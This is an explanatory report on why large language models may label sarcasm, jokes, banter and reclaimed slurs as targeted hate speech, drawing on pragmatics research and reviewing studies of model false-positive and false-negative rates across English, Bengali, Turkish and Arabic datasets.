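# Why large language models label sarcasm, jokes and banter as targeted hate speech

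## Hate speech, targeting, and how people recognise a joke or banter

Hate speech detection is the task of deciding whether a text attacks people because of who they are. Platforms use it for moderation and social scientists use it to measure abuse, and both now often use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do it. In the simplest method, zero-shot classification, the model receives a prompt containing a description of the categories and the comment to classify, with no labelled examples and no training for the task. Researchers compare its answers with a human label, usually the majority vote of several annotators. A common complaint is that these models flag sarcasm, jokes, playful insults and slang as attacks on a person or group. The complaint needs testing, because some studies report the opposite fault, that models miss hate or treat it as humour.

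In an invented exchange, Ruth posts a photograph of burnt toast. Her friend Owen comments, "You absolute muppet. People like you should be banned from kitchens." Ruth replies that this is rich from a man who once set fire to soup. A model that receives only Owen's comment could well label it targeted hate speech, because an insult directly follows "you" and "people like you should be banned" resembles a demand to exclude a group. The label would be wrong because "people like you" means people who burn toast, a group that no definition of hate speech protects. Also, although Owen is addressing Ruth, he isn't attacking her.

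### Offence, hate speech and targets

Offensive language is the widest category and includes insults, threats and swearing on any subject. Hate speech is far narrower. Definitions vary, but Culpeper (2021) finds in *Impoliteness and hate speech* that they tend to require an attack based on a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, gender, disability or sexual orientation. Ordinary rudeness can be about anything, such as a person's cooking.

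Abuse falls between offensive language and hate speech. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, define it as offence that is intentional or targeted, and they treat hate speech as abuse that concerns identity. They also note that a plain list of rude words detects offensive language fairly well, but that abuse depends much less on particular words. A system that mostly tracks rude words can therefore seem good at finding offence and still be poor at finding hate speech.

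A widely used scheme for labelling targets comes from *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) of 14,100 English tweets. Annotators first decided whether a tweet was offensive. If it was, they decided whether it insulted or threatened someone or something, or just contained untargeted swearing. If it had a target, they decided whether that was an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an event. A tweet in which somebody swears about the worst experience of their life is offensive but untargeted, while one in which somebody asks what is wrong with "these idiots" is offensive and targets a group.

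The annotators found 4,640 of the tweets offensive. Of these, 2,507 targeted an individual, 1,152 a group and 430 something else, and 551 had no target.

OLID's group category only partly overlaps with hate speech, though people oftenequate the two, as *SOLID* (2020), a larger dataset with the same three levels, does. The category includes insults based on political affiliation or any "other common characteristic", so it covers an insult to liberals or to "these idiots" even when no protected trait is involved. It also excludes a racist insult to one named person, which is hate speech on the usual definition but belongs under "individual". A model's score on OLID's group label is therefore only an approximate measure of how well it detects hate speech, and is sometimes not accurate enough.

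In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead sort abuse in two ways. It can be directed at a particular person or entity, or generalised to a whole category of people. It can also be explicit, with slurs or open insults, or implicit, where the abuse is not clear from the words alone. Calling a named user a sad little [insult] is directed and explicit. Saying that most of "them" are only good at mowing lawns is generalised and implicit, since the reader has to work out who "they" are. The paper sometimes uses "targeted" only for directed abuse, but OLID also counts an insult to a whole group as targeted, and this wider sense is more common and more useful.

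In this typology, sarcasm is one way to express abuse. One example is a comment calling a woman's intelligence breathtaking, which reads as a compliment unless the reader knows that she was a beauty pageant contestant who had just fumbled a question. A model therefore cannot let a comment through just because it seems sarcastic. Explicit words are also an unreliable guide. Waseem and colleagues note that people use abusive terms colloquially, and that the people these terms insult use them too. In a relabelled version of OLID, Yin and Zubiaga found that 2,163 of 2,927 abusive tweets contained no word from their long lists of slurs and profanity, while 583 of the 9,460 tweets that annotators had found unobjectionable did contain one.

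These distinctions separate the two faults in the toast example. One is seeing a target where there is none. Plain swearing can lead to this mistake, and classifiers made it before language models did. Zampieri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words and gave it the offensive tweets from their test set. It recovered only 22% of the untargeted ones, about six out of 27, and labelled the rest as targeted insults. The sample was tiny and the system crude, but the error is understandable. The training data held 3,876 targeted tweets and 524 untargeted ones, so "targeted" was usually the right guess for a tweet with a swear word.

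The other error is to recognise correctly that a comment is directed at somebody, but wrongly infer that this person is a victim. Culpeper distinguishes three roles that people conflate in everyday talk. The addressee is the person spoken to, the target is the person the speaker means to attack, and the victim is whoever suffers harm. On some theories, hate speech has victims whatever the speaker intended. In Owen's comment, Ruth is only the addressee. In incitement, the speaker addresses sympathisers, and the target may not even be present. The word "you" identifies the addressee, but not necessarily the target or the victim.

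This account may lean too heavily on what the speaker meant. Culpeper reports evidence that people take offence at acts they believe to be unintentional, and he argues that people often blame speakers for offence they should have foreseen. English law is partly similar. Under the Crime and Disorder Act 1998, an offence counts as aggravated if the offender either demonstrates hostility based on the victim's race or religion or is motivated by such hostility. Some legal scholars worry that the "demonstrates" route catches people who blurt something out in the heat of the moment. Others reply that it is enough for the speaker to have known the insult would probably demean someone's identity. On either view, "I was only joking" is an incomplete defence, and annotators who flag a joke about a protected group need not have misunderstood it. The errors this report examines are those where the model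 labels a comment as hate speech but people who read it judge it harmless.

### How people tell play from attack

Owen's comment works because Ruth knows that he doesn't mean it. In 1983 Geoffrey Leech, a linguist at Lancaster University, described this kind of exchange in a rule he called the Banter Principle. Culpeper, van Dorst and Gillings (2025), in *A corpus-based exploration of British English impoliteness formulae*, quote the rule and broadly adopt it. Under the rule, a speaker shows solidarity by saying something to the hearer that is obviously impolite and obviously untrue. The hearer sees that nobody could mean it sincerely, so they reject the literal meaning and take the remark as friendly. The reasoning borrows from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that hearers expect speakers to say what they believe, and look for another point when a speaker openly doesn't.

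In *Where does 'banter' come from?*, the linguist Trudgill explains that insults can signal friendship because people can safely be rude only to those they know and like. In Britain and Ireland, speakers also tease near-strangers to show that they would like to be friends. Trudgill warns that this fails elsewhere, including in parts of the United States, where hearers may take the remark as simple rudeness even when the speaker is smiling. His example of banter contains no rude words. Someone says they have worked flat out for sixteen hours, and a friend asks whether they've been taking things a bit easy today.

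Culpeper and colleagues describe experimental work by Nikos Vergis that supports the role of sincerity. When participants inferred that the speaker of an impolite remark was less sincere, they found the remark more teasing and friendly. Harsh remarks between people who were close did not come across as hostile or mean.

Jonathan Culpeper and colleagues admit that Leech's rule does not fit some banter. People trade insults for fun, with no hidden compliment, and the insult may be partly true (Ruth did burn the toast). Culpeper's broader notion of mock impoliteness fits these cases better. Lancaster University's *Contexts*, an introduction to his research, includes a story about a guest who arrives at seven for a party that began at five. The host, a friend, calls him a "silly bugger". The phrase is a stock insult, but the guest can tell it is not genuine because it does not match their warm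 relationship, and a laugh or smile helps make this clear.

According to the same page, context often fails to cancel an insult. Rude words are so striking that people tend to fix on them and take offence without searching the situation for reasons not to. Shouted abuse can sting army recruits even when they know it is part of the training. So a model that gives too much weight to the rude word and too little to the setting is making a mistake that people also make. We would need measurements to know whether models make it more often.

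Sarcasm needs a different explanation, because a sarcastic speaker usually is hostile to something. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed that an ironic speaker echoes a thought that belongs to someone else, or to people in general, and shows scorn for it. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) gives an example in which two friends go to a restaurant that Diana recommended. The main course is dreadful, and one tells the other that the food is "really succulent", echoing Diana's opinion to reject it. In a rival theory, the speaker acts the part of a person who would say such a thing sincerely. In both theories, the attitude is dismissive, and the speaker leaves the hearer to infer it.

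The target of the scorn matters most in deciding whether a sarcastic comment is hate speech. Suppose a news story reports that a woman has navigated a yacht around the world, and a reader comments, "Incredible, given that women can't read maps." Taken literally, the comment insults women, but the commenter is mocking people who believe women can't read maps. A model that doesn't recognise that the commenter is repeating this belief to mock it will attribute the belief to the commenter and get the target wrong. The model would still be right to detect contempt, which is part of what makes sarcasm harder to label than banter.

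The echoic account also implies that some irony needs more background than the rest. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, point out that a speaker can always echo a general norm. Everyone wishes people would be on time, so "You're so punctual!" is ironic when said to almost any latecomer. But mock criticism needs a particular expectation that hearers can trace to particular people. If John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, "John was certainly knocked out early" is ironic only if somebody had predicted or hoped that he would lose. They also give an affectionate example, in which a husband fiddles his travel expenses to buy his wife a present and she tells him "You're so naughty", echoing a reproach that others might make but that she doesn't share.

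Sperber and Wilson's account seems to have a fairly direct consequence for moderation, though they were not writing about it. A comment that looks hostile but isn't has the form of mock criticism, the form that depends most on knowing who thinks what. Most readers will recognise the source when the comment draws on a famous stereotype, like the one about women and maps, but a private joke between two friends gives them no such source.

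Reclaimed slurs are an extreme case of this dependence on the speaker. A reclaimed slur is a word that outsiders use to insult a group but that its members use among themselves without hostile meaning. The same wording can be friendly or hostile, depending on who is speaking to whom. Yin and Zubiaga list reclamation among the reasons a slur may be harmless, along with the use of such words in African American English. They warn that a model that flags these uses could discriminate against the people it is meant to protect.

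It is less clear how hearers manage this. They might reason it out each time, as with Leech's banter, or the friendly sense might be a second meaning that members of the group have learnt. Vergis and Terkourafi's *The M-word* favours the learnt meaning for at least some words. It examines *re malaka*, an ordinary Greek insult that can also mean roughly "dude". In their questionnaire the friendly sense prevailed throughout, and respondents agreed far less about the insulting one. They propose that young men who are close understand the friendly sense automatically, without inference. *Malaka* is not a slur against a protected group, so this is only an analogy. If the analogy holds, reading reclaimed slurs correctly would require knowing how the community talks as well as reasoning skilfully about speakers' intentions.

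### What an isolated comment loses

Hearers, then, combine the words with several kinds of evidence that lie outside them:

- The relationship between the speakers, which is what makes an insult obviously insincere. A stranger who wrote Owen's two sentences under a photograph of a woman in a headscarf would be saying something else entirely.
- Shared knowledge, including knowledge of the speaker. In experiments that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review, participants found the same statement more sarcastic from a comedian than from an English professor, and a speaker's occupation mattered most when the situation itself gave no lead.
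- Tone of voice, facial expression and gesture.
- Earlier turns. In another experiment from that review, people were likelier to hear "We are definitely lost!" as ironic, from a speaker who had found her way, if somebody had said earlier in the story that they were getting lost.
- The reply. Ruth's crack about the soup shows how she took the joke.

Earlier turns matter for insults as much as for irony. Lancaster University reproduces some graffiti from a library desk, apparently written by three people. The first wishes everyone luck in their exams, the second answers with crude abuse, and the third insults the second. The third line is rude, but it seems much milder than the second because the second writer has already lowered the standard for the exchange. This effect disappears when someone sees the third line alone.

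A hearer's reply helps show whether a remark is banter, but it doesn't settle the question. Culpeper and colleagues quote a real conversation in which one speaker tells another "you are a cheeky beggar" and the other replies "I'm a cheeky beggar?" They treat this challenge as a sign that the remark was impolite, but a couple of pages later they cite the same remark as playful banter. Both readings are reasonable, and in their view banter still involves impoliteness at some level.

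Their study also shows how missing context affects trained readers. They searched 11.5 million words of everyday British conversation for stock insults, dismissals and similar phrases, and all three coded a sample of 231 cases. They first worked from a spreadsheet without speaker labels, so they could not see where one person stopped and another began. All three had trouble interpreting some of the lines, so they started again in the full corpus, where they could see the surrounding talk. Even then, they agreed far less about banter than about impoliteness. At least one of them saw banter in 38 of the 231 cases, but all three saw it in only six. They attributed this partly to not having the speakers' voices and gestures, and to not knowing their habits.

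The sample also suggests how weak wording is as evidence. The three coders judged about 63% of the phrases to be impolite in context, counting banter as impolite. The figure was 39% for statements of the form "you are so" or "you are such a" plus something negative. It was 91% for "shut up", though that phrase sometimes expressed only disbelief. In 63 cases, at least one coder thought the speaker was reporting or imagining somebody else's rudeness, as people do when they retell an argument. A quoted insult like this has the same grammar as an attack but may not be aimed at anyone present.

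Culpeper and colleagues cite research that found that, without context, people tend to take phrases made of "you" and a noun as insults, even when the noun is neutral ("you theoretician") or made up. A model that flags "You absolute muppet" when given no context is behaving much as those people did.

Missing context may not explain every false alarm, though. Even an isolated comment can contain clues that it is a joke, such as an implausible ban from the kitchen or a very mild insult like "muppet". More importantly, the annotators who supply the human labels have usually read the comment in isolation too. If they recognise a joke from the text alone and the model flags it, missing context cannot be the whole explanation, because the model failed to use clues in the text. The comparison is unfair, however, if the annotators knew the thread or the speaker and the model did not. A good study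 has to make clear whether the annotators and the model had the same context.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a comment that the model flags but people labelled harmless. A false negative is one that people labelled hateful but the model does not flag. Three measures recur in this research and are easy to confuse. Recall is the share of comments labelled hateful that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of comments labelled harmless that the model flags. Precision is the share of comments flagged by the model that people labelled hateful.

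Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments and annotators label 200 of them hateful. A model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 180 of the 200 hateful comments, but it also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones.

| | Model flags | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: hateful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human label: harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

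Of the model's 670 flags, 180 are correct, a precision of 27%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the model agrees with the annotators on 94.9% of the comments, and a program that never flagged anything would agree on 98%.

The low precision comes from the rarity of hate. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of comments that are hateful, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

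With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the same model has a precision of 27% when 2% of comments are hateful and 89% when 30% are. Research datasets are seldom ordinary samples. Zampieri and colleagues chose search terms that would keep offensive tweets at around 30% of OLID, because the vast majority of tweets are inoffensive. A model that has high precision on such a dataset may not have it on a live forum.

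It can also conceal a high false positive rate. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) tested several language models, without giving them examples, on 982 texts, of which annotators had labelled 47% toxic. Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech. Atil and colleagues hold that hate speech always has a target, while toxic language may just be aggressive swearing, and they note that some swearing is neither ("you are f\*\*\*ing beautiful"). GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, reached a precision of 70% and a recall of 85%. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 33%, meaning that the model flagged roughly one in three of the texts that annotators had not labelled toxic. This rate is not a reliable guide to everyday comments, because most of these texts concern a social group of some kind, and harmless remarks about ethnicity or religion are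 probably harder to label than harmless remarks about everyday subjects.

An overall false positive rate doesn't show how often a model mislabels jokes. In the forum example, if 400 of the 9,800 harmless comments are banter and the model flags 200 of those, its false positive rate is 50% for banter and about 3% for the other harmless comments, but still 5% overall. A model that spread the same 490 mistakes evenly would flag only 20 of the 400. To tell these two models apart, researchers have to sort the harmless comments by kind before counting the mistakes, which means relying on annotators, who often disagree about what is banter.

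## How often models flag comments that people do not

Few studies sort harmless comments into kinds such as sarcasm, jokes and banter. Most give the same texts to models and people and count how often each flags a text that the other does not, which shows whether a model flags too much or too little overall. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in the texts and the wording of the prompts.

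### Implicit hate and the early chat models

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's LLaMA-2-7b, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7b and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, all long superseded, on statements from three English datasets of implicit hate. They used five prompts: a yes-or-no question, a multiple-choice version, a sentence to complete with "hateful" or "neutral", a question that also asked for an explanation, and one that also asked who the target was. Each prompt included six labelled examples, three of them hateful.

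Zhang and colleagues report the gap between recall and precision. Recall is higher than precision exactly when a model wrongly flags more texts than it misses, so the gap shows which error is more common. For example, if 100 texts are hateful, a model with 90% recall and 50% precision misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 90 others.

On the Latent Hatred dataset, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. LLaMA-2's gap on the same dataset was 17 points when it was asked only the yes-or-no question and 24 when it also had to name the target. When LLaMA-2 had to explain its answer, its errors were fairly balanced on all three datasets. GPT-3.5 instead erred slightly towards missing hate.

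Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to harmless statements that combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic. Their example is a news headline, "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports hostility without expressing any. The excess was much smaller on the ToxiGen dataset, where a harmless statement might mention Muslims migrating in the 19th century, or no group at all. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways. For instance, ToxiGen's statements are machine-generated, and all three models did better on them. The comparison also doesn't address jokes or separate the effect of the group from that of the topic.

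Moderators cannot reliably screen out false alarms by ignoring the flags a model is least confident about. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, by repeating the question with variations and counting the votes, and by reading the probability the model gave its answer. With every method, the scores clustered in a narrow range, however hard the dataset was. On Latent Hatred, most vote shares and answer probabilities for LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 were above 0.9, though the models were often wrong.

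A useful confidence score should be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random on Latent Hatred, the chance that the wrong one had the lower score ranged from 0.50 (a coin toss) to 0.67. On ToxiGen, the answer probabilities did much better, at 0.89 to 0.96, but there were fewer errors. The confidence percentages that models stated are weaker evidence, because the six examples in the prompt all gave confidences between 60% and 90%, which the models may have copied.

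### A newer model and machine-written hate

A much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, also flags too much in at least one setting. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used it to label thousands of texts. To check its reliability, they ran it on HateBench, a collection by Xinyue Shen and colleagues that people had already labeled. Its 7,838 texts concern 34 identity groups, including Mormons and people with hearing impairments. Six language models wrote them in reply to requests to say something positive, neutral or toxic about a group, sometimes with extra instructions designed to defeat the models' safety training.

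GPT-5-mini's label differed from the human label on 1,066 texts. It labelled as hate 748 texts that people had labelled non-hate (about 18% of the non-hate texts), and it made the opposite error on 270 (about 7% of the hate texts). It classified the other 48 as refusals to answer.

Some of the 748 may be human mistakes, which Becker and colleagues didn't recheck. They labelled 900 newly generated texts by hand, 100 from each of nine models, and compared their labels with those of the judge, GPT-5-mini. It again erred mostly towards hate, with 58 false positives and 19 false negatives. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is about three to one in both sets, so careless labelling in the original collection is probably not the main cause of the imbalance.

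The prompt may be part of the cause. It includes the United Nations definition of hate speech, which is also limited to attacks based on identity, and a warning that profanity is not necessarily hate. But two of its four examples of hate are personal abuse with no clear link to identity. One tells somebody to kill themselves and calls them a pervert, and the other offers a crude insult as a way to test whether a filter will react. A model that follows these two examples would flag insults that the definition excludes, which is the mistake in the toast example. Nobody has rerun the judge without them, so it is unknown how many of the 748 errors they caused.

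The errors also depended heavily on which model had written the text. GPT-5-mini disagreed with people on 6% of the texts by GPT-3.5 but on 29% of those by OPT, a 2022 model from Meta whose output can resemble Reddit posts. In the new sample it disagreed on 36 of OPT's 100 texts, and most of these were false positives. Either the Reddit-like style or incoherence could be responsible. The smaller models sometimes wrote nonsense, and it is hard to say whether nonsense about an identity group is hateful.

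Language models wrote the text in HateBench, which limits what it can show about banter. A model can imitate a joke, but the joke isn't part of a real friendship. The 748 errors are therefore good evidence that GPT-5-mini over-flags statements about identity groups under this prompt, but much weaker evidence about how it treats banter between friends like Owen and Ruth.

### Bengali comments and the opposite error

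*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with ordinary comments. It covers more than 58,000 Bengali comments from six platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled the comments for topic, sentiment, hate and sarcasm, and human annotators labelled a sample of 500 under the same scheme. On average, the models missed 79.9% of the comments that people found hateful and 75.0% of those that people found sarcastic.

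These rates are based on only 46 hateful comments and 35 sarcastic ones, so the margin of error for a single model would be roughly 12 percentage points either way for hate and 14 for sarcasm. The rates are also averages across four models that differed widely. Claude labelled 26 comments hateful, while the other three labelled between 9 and 11. Claude labelled 33 comments sarcastic, close to the human total, and Gemini labelled only two.

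According to the published averages, the models labelled 14 of the 500 comments hateful, including about nine of the 46 that people had flagged. The other five or so were false positives, about 1% of the 454 harmless comments. The average model in this study therefore missed about eight hateful comments for every harmless one it flagged.

The instructions encouraged this, since both people and models were supposed to answer "No" when a comment was unclear. The models' prompt also included an instruction to use neutral labels "where appropriate". The models received the comments in a spreadsheet to fill in, and may have treated each one less carefully than if they had received it alone. Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions for the missed hate, but they report no comparison with a prompt that lacks the default answer, and the models may just be worse at Bengali.

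The human labels may also be too broad. The guidelines count attacks on "identity or personhood" as hateful, and one of their sample hateful comments tells someone they are useless. By the usual definition that is an insult, not hate speech, and between friends it could be banter. Some of the 46 comments may be similar, in which case a model was arguably right not to flag them.

A model that overlooks sarcasm can miss hate or flag a harmless comment. If it takes sarcastic praise of refugees literally, it misses the hate. Taking the comment about women and maps literally produces a false alarm. Pramanik and colleagues report the sarcasm and hate labels separately, so their figures don't show how often either error happened.

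Another, larger Bengali study doesn't show whether models flag too many comments or too few. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bengali (Bangla) comments. Three graduate students chose the labels by vote. Half the comments were "Not Hateful", and the other half fell into five categories, such as "Violence" and "Offensive". The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A model could get the same scores by flagging too much or too little.

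The study still gives reason for caution about the labels and prompts behind such counts. One comment says that a man should be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB. The annotators labelled it "Violence", although it could be an exaggerated call for his dismissal. The dataset also files it under gender, which the comment doesn't mention. Some models' labels changed a great deal with the prompt. Hasan and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo in one prompt that it was annotating as a journalist and in another that it was not, and about 31% of its labels differed between the two, so a false positive rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

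### The comparison that would test the claim

None of these counts shows whether joking makes a false alarm more likely. For that, researchers need the false positive rate on harmless joking comments, *f*<sub>j</sub>, and the rate on harmless plain ones, *f*<sub>p</sub>. The claim predicts that

*f*<sub>j</sub> − *f*<sub>p</sub> > 0.

In the forum example, the difference is about 47 percentage points for the model that flagged half of the banter and zero for the model that spread its mistakes evenly.

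The subtraction is needed because a model that flags nearly everything would also have a high *f*<sub>j</sub>. The two sets of comments should cover the same subjects. If the jokes are about religion and the plain comments are about football, the difference might only reflect the models' trouble with comments about sensitive groups. Each comment needs two human labels, one for hate and one for joking. If annotators mislabel many plain comments as jokes, or many jokes as plain, the measured difference will usually be smaller than the true one.

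Unlike precision, the difference doesn't depend on how common hate is, so it is a better guide. But it doesn't show how much a type of error matters overall, because a model can badly over-flag a kind of comment that is rare. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), models badly over-flag remarks about border control, but these remarks account for only about 3% of the disagreements between people and models.

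### Sarcastic and plain comments on the same subjects

The closest match to this test is the small Turkish dataset in *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, October 2026). It contains 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a discussion site where users write short entries under a shared title. The researchers chose titles about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, or immigrants and refugees that were likely to attract hostility. Three native speakers, two of them the researchers, labelled each entry for hate and sarcasm and then discussed their disagreements.

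| | Plain | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 124 | 107 |
| Hateful | 154 | 94 |

In one harmless sarcastic entry, the writer responds to a title question about whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do. The title contains an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and the writer is making fun of the question. In a hateful sarcastic entry, under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, the writer calls them brothers and asks why they shouldn't enjoy themselves. Both entries look mild, so the reader has to work out who the target is.

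The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B zero-shot. The Turkish prompt defined hate speech as content that demeans, threatens or encourages violence against people because of their identity, and asked for a label and a short justification. Both models kept fairly high recall on sarcastic entries, but their precision fell substantially. Smaller classifiers that the researchers had trained on existing Turkish hate speech data instead missed more of the sarcastic hate speech.

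Precision can fall without a rise in the false positive rate, because it also depends on how common hate is. Hate makes up 55% of the plain entries but only 47% of the sarcastic ones, so a model with 80% precision on plain entries would drop to 74% on sarcastic ones even if sarcasm had no effect on its recall or false positive rate. A much larger fall than that, with recall steady, would mean that the model flags harmless sarcasm more often than harmless plain speech. "Substantial" suggests a larger fall, so the result probably supports the claim for these two models.

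The support has limits. With 107 and 124 harmless entries, the margin of error on the difference between the two false positive rates is around 11 percentage points if the rates are about 30% and 20%. The annotators agreed less about sarcasm than about hate. They were also told to work out what a sarcastic entry really meant before judging it, while the models received only a definition, so a better prompt might close part of the gap. Metin and Keküllüoğlu also left out entries whose hateful content was aimed only at individuals, so their dataset tests sarcasm about groups and reveals little about insults between friends.

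### Jokes labelled for harm

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection of text jokes, 2,000 in English and 1,000 in Arabic. Seven annotators labelled every joke as safe or harmful, and the researchers gave each model the same instruction to do so. They emphasise how many harmful jokes the models caught, but the number of safe jokes the models flagged can be calculated from the reported accuracy and recall. The rates for a selection of models on the English jokes are below.

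| Model | Safe jokes flagged (of 917) | Harmful jokes missed (of 1,083) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 5% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 65% |
| ALLaM-7B | 44% | 9% |
| Jais-13B | 68% | 19% |

The well-known commercial models seldom flagged safe jokes and far more often missed harmful ones. GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse in Arabic, flagging about 12% of the safe jokes and missing 23% of the harmful ones. ALLaM and Jais, two small models built for Arabic, over-flagged the most. ALLaM did so in Arabic as well as English, flagging about three-quarters of the safe Arabic jokes.

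These figures are evidence against the idea that current models treat joking itself as a sign of harm. They provide little evidence about harder cases, because under the annotation guideline a joke is safe only if it is "strictly devoid" of sensitive themes such as sex, violence, race and religion. A typical safe joke is a pun about taking steps to avoid elevators. It doesn't insult anyone, use the word "you" or mention a group, so a model has little to mistake for an attack.

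The same guideline makes the harmful class very broad. The class includes a pun about Viagra and studying hard, and a joke comparing a wife to buried treasure that takes a map and a shovel to find. Neither is hate speech by the usual definition, though the second is about killing one's wife. A model that labelled them harmless would be counted as missing harm, but many readers would agree with its labels. The collection also has no plain texts, so *f*<sub>p</sub> is missing and the difference can't be calculated.

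HaHackathon, a dataset from a 2021 research competition, contains 10,000 English texts, of which 6,179 are labelled humorous, according to *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), a paper from one of the competing teams. The texts also have offence ratings on a scale up to five, and about 42% were rated not offensive at all. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that twenty people rated each text. It uses 737 jokes from HaHackathon that belittle a group to study how models respond when the speaker and listener change.

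The test would be simple to run on HaHackathon. Researchers could split the roughly 4,200 texts that nobody found offensive into humorous and serious, then count how many of each a model flags as hate. With around 2,000 texts in each group, they could detect a difference of three or four percentage points. But researchers have mostly used HaHackathon to test whether models recognise humour. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes tests of this kind on HaHackathon and similar collections, which often found that models such as GPT-3 struggled, especially with wordplay. These results don't show how often models flag jokes as hate, because a model that fails to notice a joke may still label it harmless.

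Missing context would explain fewer of the errors on HaHackathon than on forum comments, because most jokes are written for strangers and don't require the reader to know the teller or the earlier conversation. But the dataset would leave banter almost untested, since it may contain few insults between friends, such as those written under a friend's photograph.

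## What the wrongly flagged comments have in common

Counting how often a model disagrees with people doesn't explain why, so researchers read a sample of the errors and code each one by its likely cause, such as swearing or sarcasm. Rude words, misidentified targets and joking all recur among the false positives, but in some studies joking is more common among the harmful comments that models miss.

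### GPT-4's mistakes in 2023

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) categorized errors made by GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They took 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of which were toxic according to the median score of five raters. GPT-4 scored each comment from 1 to 10, using a definition of toxicity that was roughly "a rude comment that might make someone leave a discussion". With a cut-off of 5, it caught 78% of the toxic comments, and 71% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Those figures imply about 1,600 false positives and 1,100 misses. Two coders read 100 of each.

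Bad language or stereotypes explained 34% of the false positives, even where the comment was neutral or friendly. One comment said that somebody "wears jean shorts", using a form of the n-word roughly where others would say "dude". GPT-4's stated reason for the flag was the racial slur. In another 28% of cases, the coders agreed with GPT-4 rather than the raters. Most of the rest concerned tone (13%) or sexual content (10%).

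Humour isn't among the listed causes of false positives. Those causes cover 93 of the 100 wrongly flagged comments, so humour was the main cause of at most seven, unless some of the comments coded as "tone" were jokes. Humour was the second most common cause of misses. GPT-4 excused 23 of the 100 missed comments as sarcasm or humour, although the raters had found them toxic.

This second figure weakens the claim that models flag jokes because they can't recognise them. In those 23 cases, GPT-4 identified joking, or what it took for joking, and treated it as a reason not to flag the comment. Across all of GPT-4's errors, 23% of the misses would be about 250 toxic comments excused as jokes, while 7% of the false positives would be about 110 harmless comments. GPT-4 may still have handled harmless jokes badly, since nobody counted the ones it left unflagged, but these numbers don't fit a model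 that simply mistakes joking for hostility.

The pattern was similar when Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with the human moderators of r/worldnews, a large Reddit forum. Sarcasm explained 8% of the false positives (roughly six comments) and 21% of the misses (roughly 34). The study's coders also agreed with GPT-3.5 on 48% of its supposed false positives. One was "Lol you're a fucking idiot", which the moderators had left up despite a rule against personal attacks.

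### Three models on YouTube comments

In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on cyberbullying, which doesn't have to involve a protected trait. All three models have since been superseded. Muminovic randomly sampled 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos about gaming, lifestyle, food and music, using only videos where more than 20% of a pilot sample of 1,000 comments was abusive. Nearly all the comments were in English, with a few in Arabic and Indonesian.

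Muminovic and a second annotator independently labelled every comment, counting bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults and death-related threats as harmful. They agreed on 91% of the comments and settled the others by discussion, which left 1,334 harmful comments and 3,746 harmless ones. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. With about a quarter of the comments harmful, 91% agreement implies a kappa nearer 0.77, but either figure is high for this kind of task.

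Each model received one comment at a time with the same short prompt. The prompt asked whether the comment contained "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language", told the model to consider context and tone, and allowed only the answers 0 and 1.

| Model | Harmless comments flagged (of 3,746) | Harmful comments missed (of 1,334) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 143 (3.8%) | 212 | 88.7% | 84.1% |
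| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 354 (9.5%) | 167 | 76.7% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83 (2.2%) | 373 | 92.0% | 72.0% |

Only Gemini flagged more harmless comments than it missed harmful ones. The prompt may have caused some of the false positives, because "harmful language" is broader than the category the annotators used. A model could reasonably apply the term to a rude remark that fell short of a severe insult. The instruction to consider context was also of limited use, because the models had no video or thread to refer to, whereas Muminovic had chosen the videos and knew what they were about.

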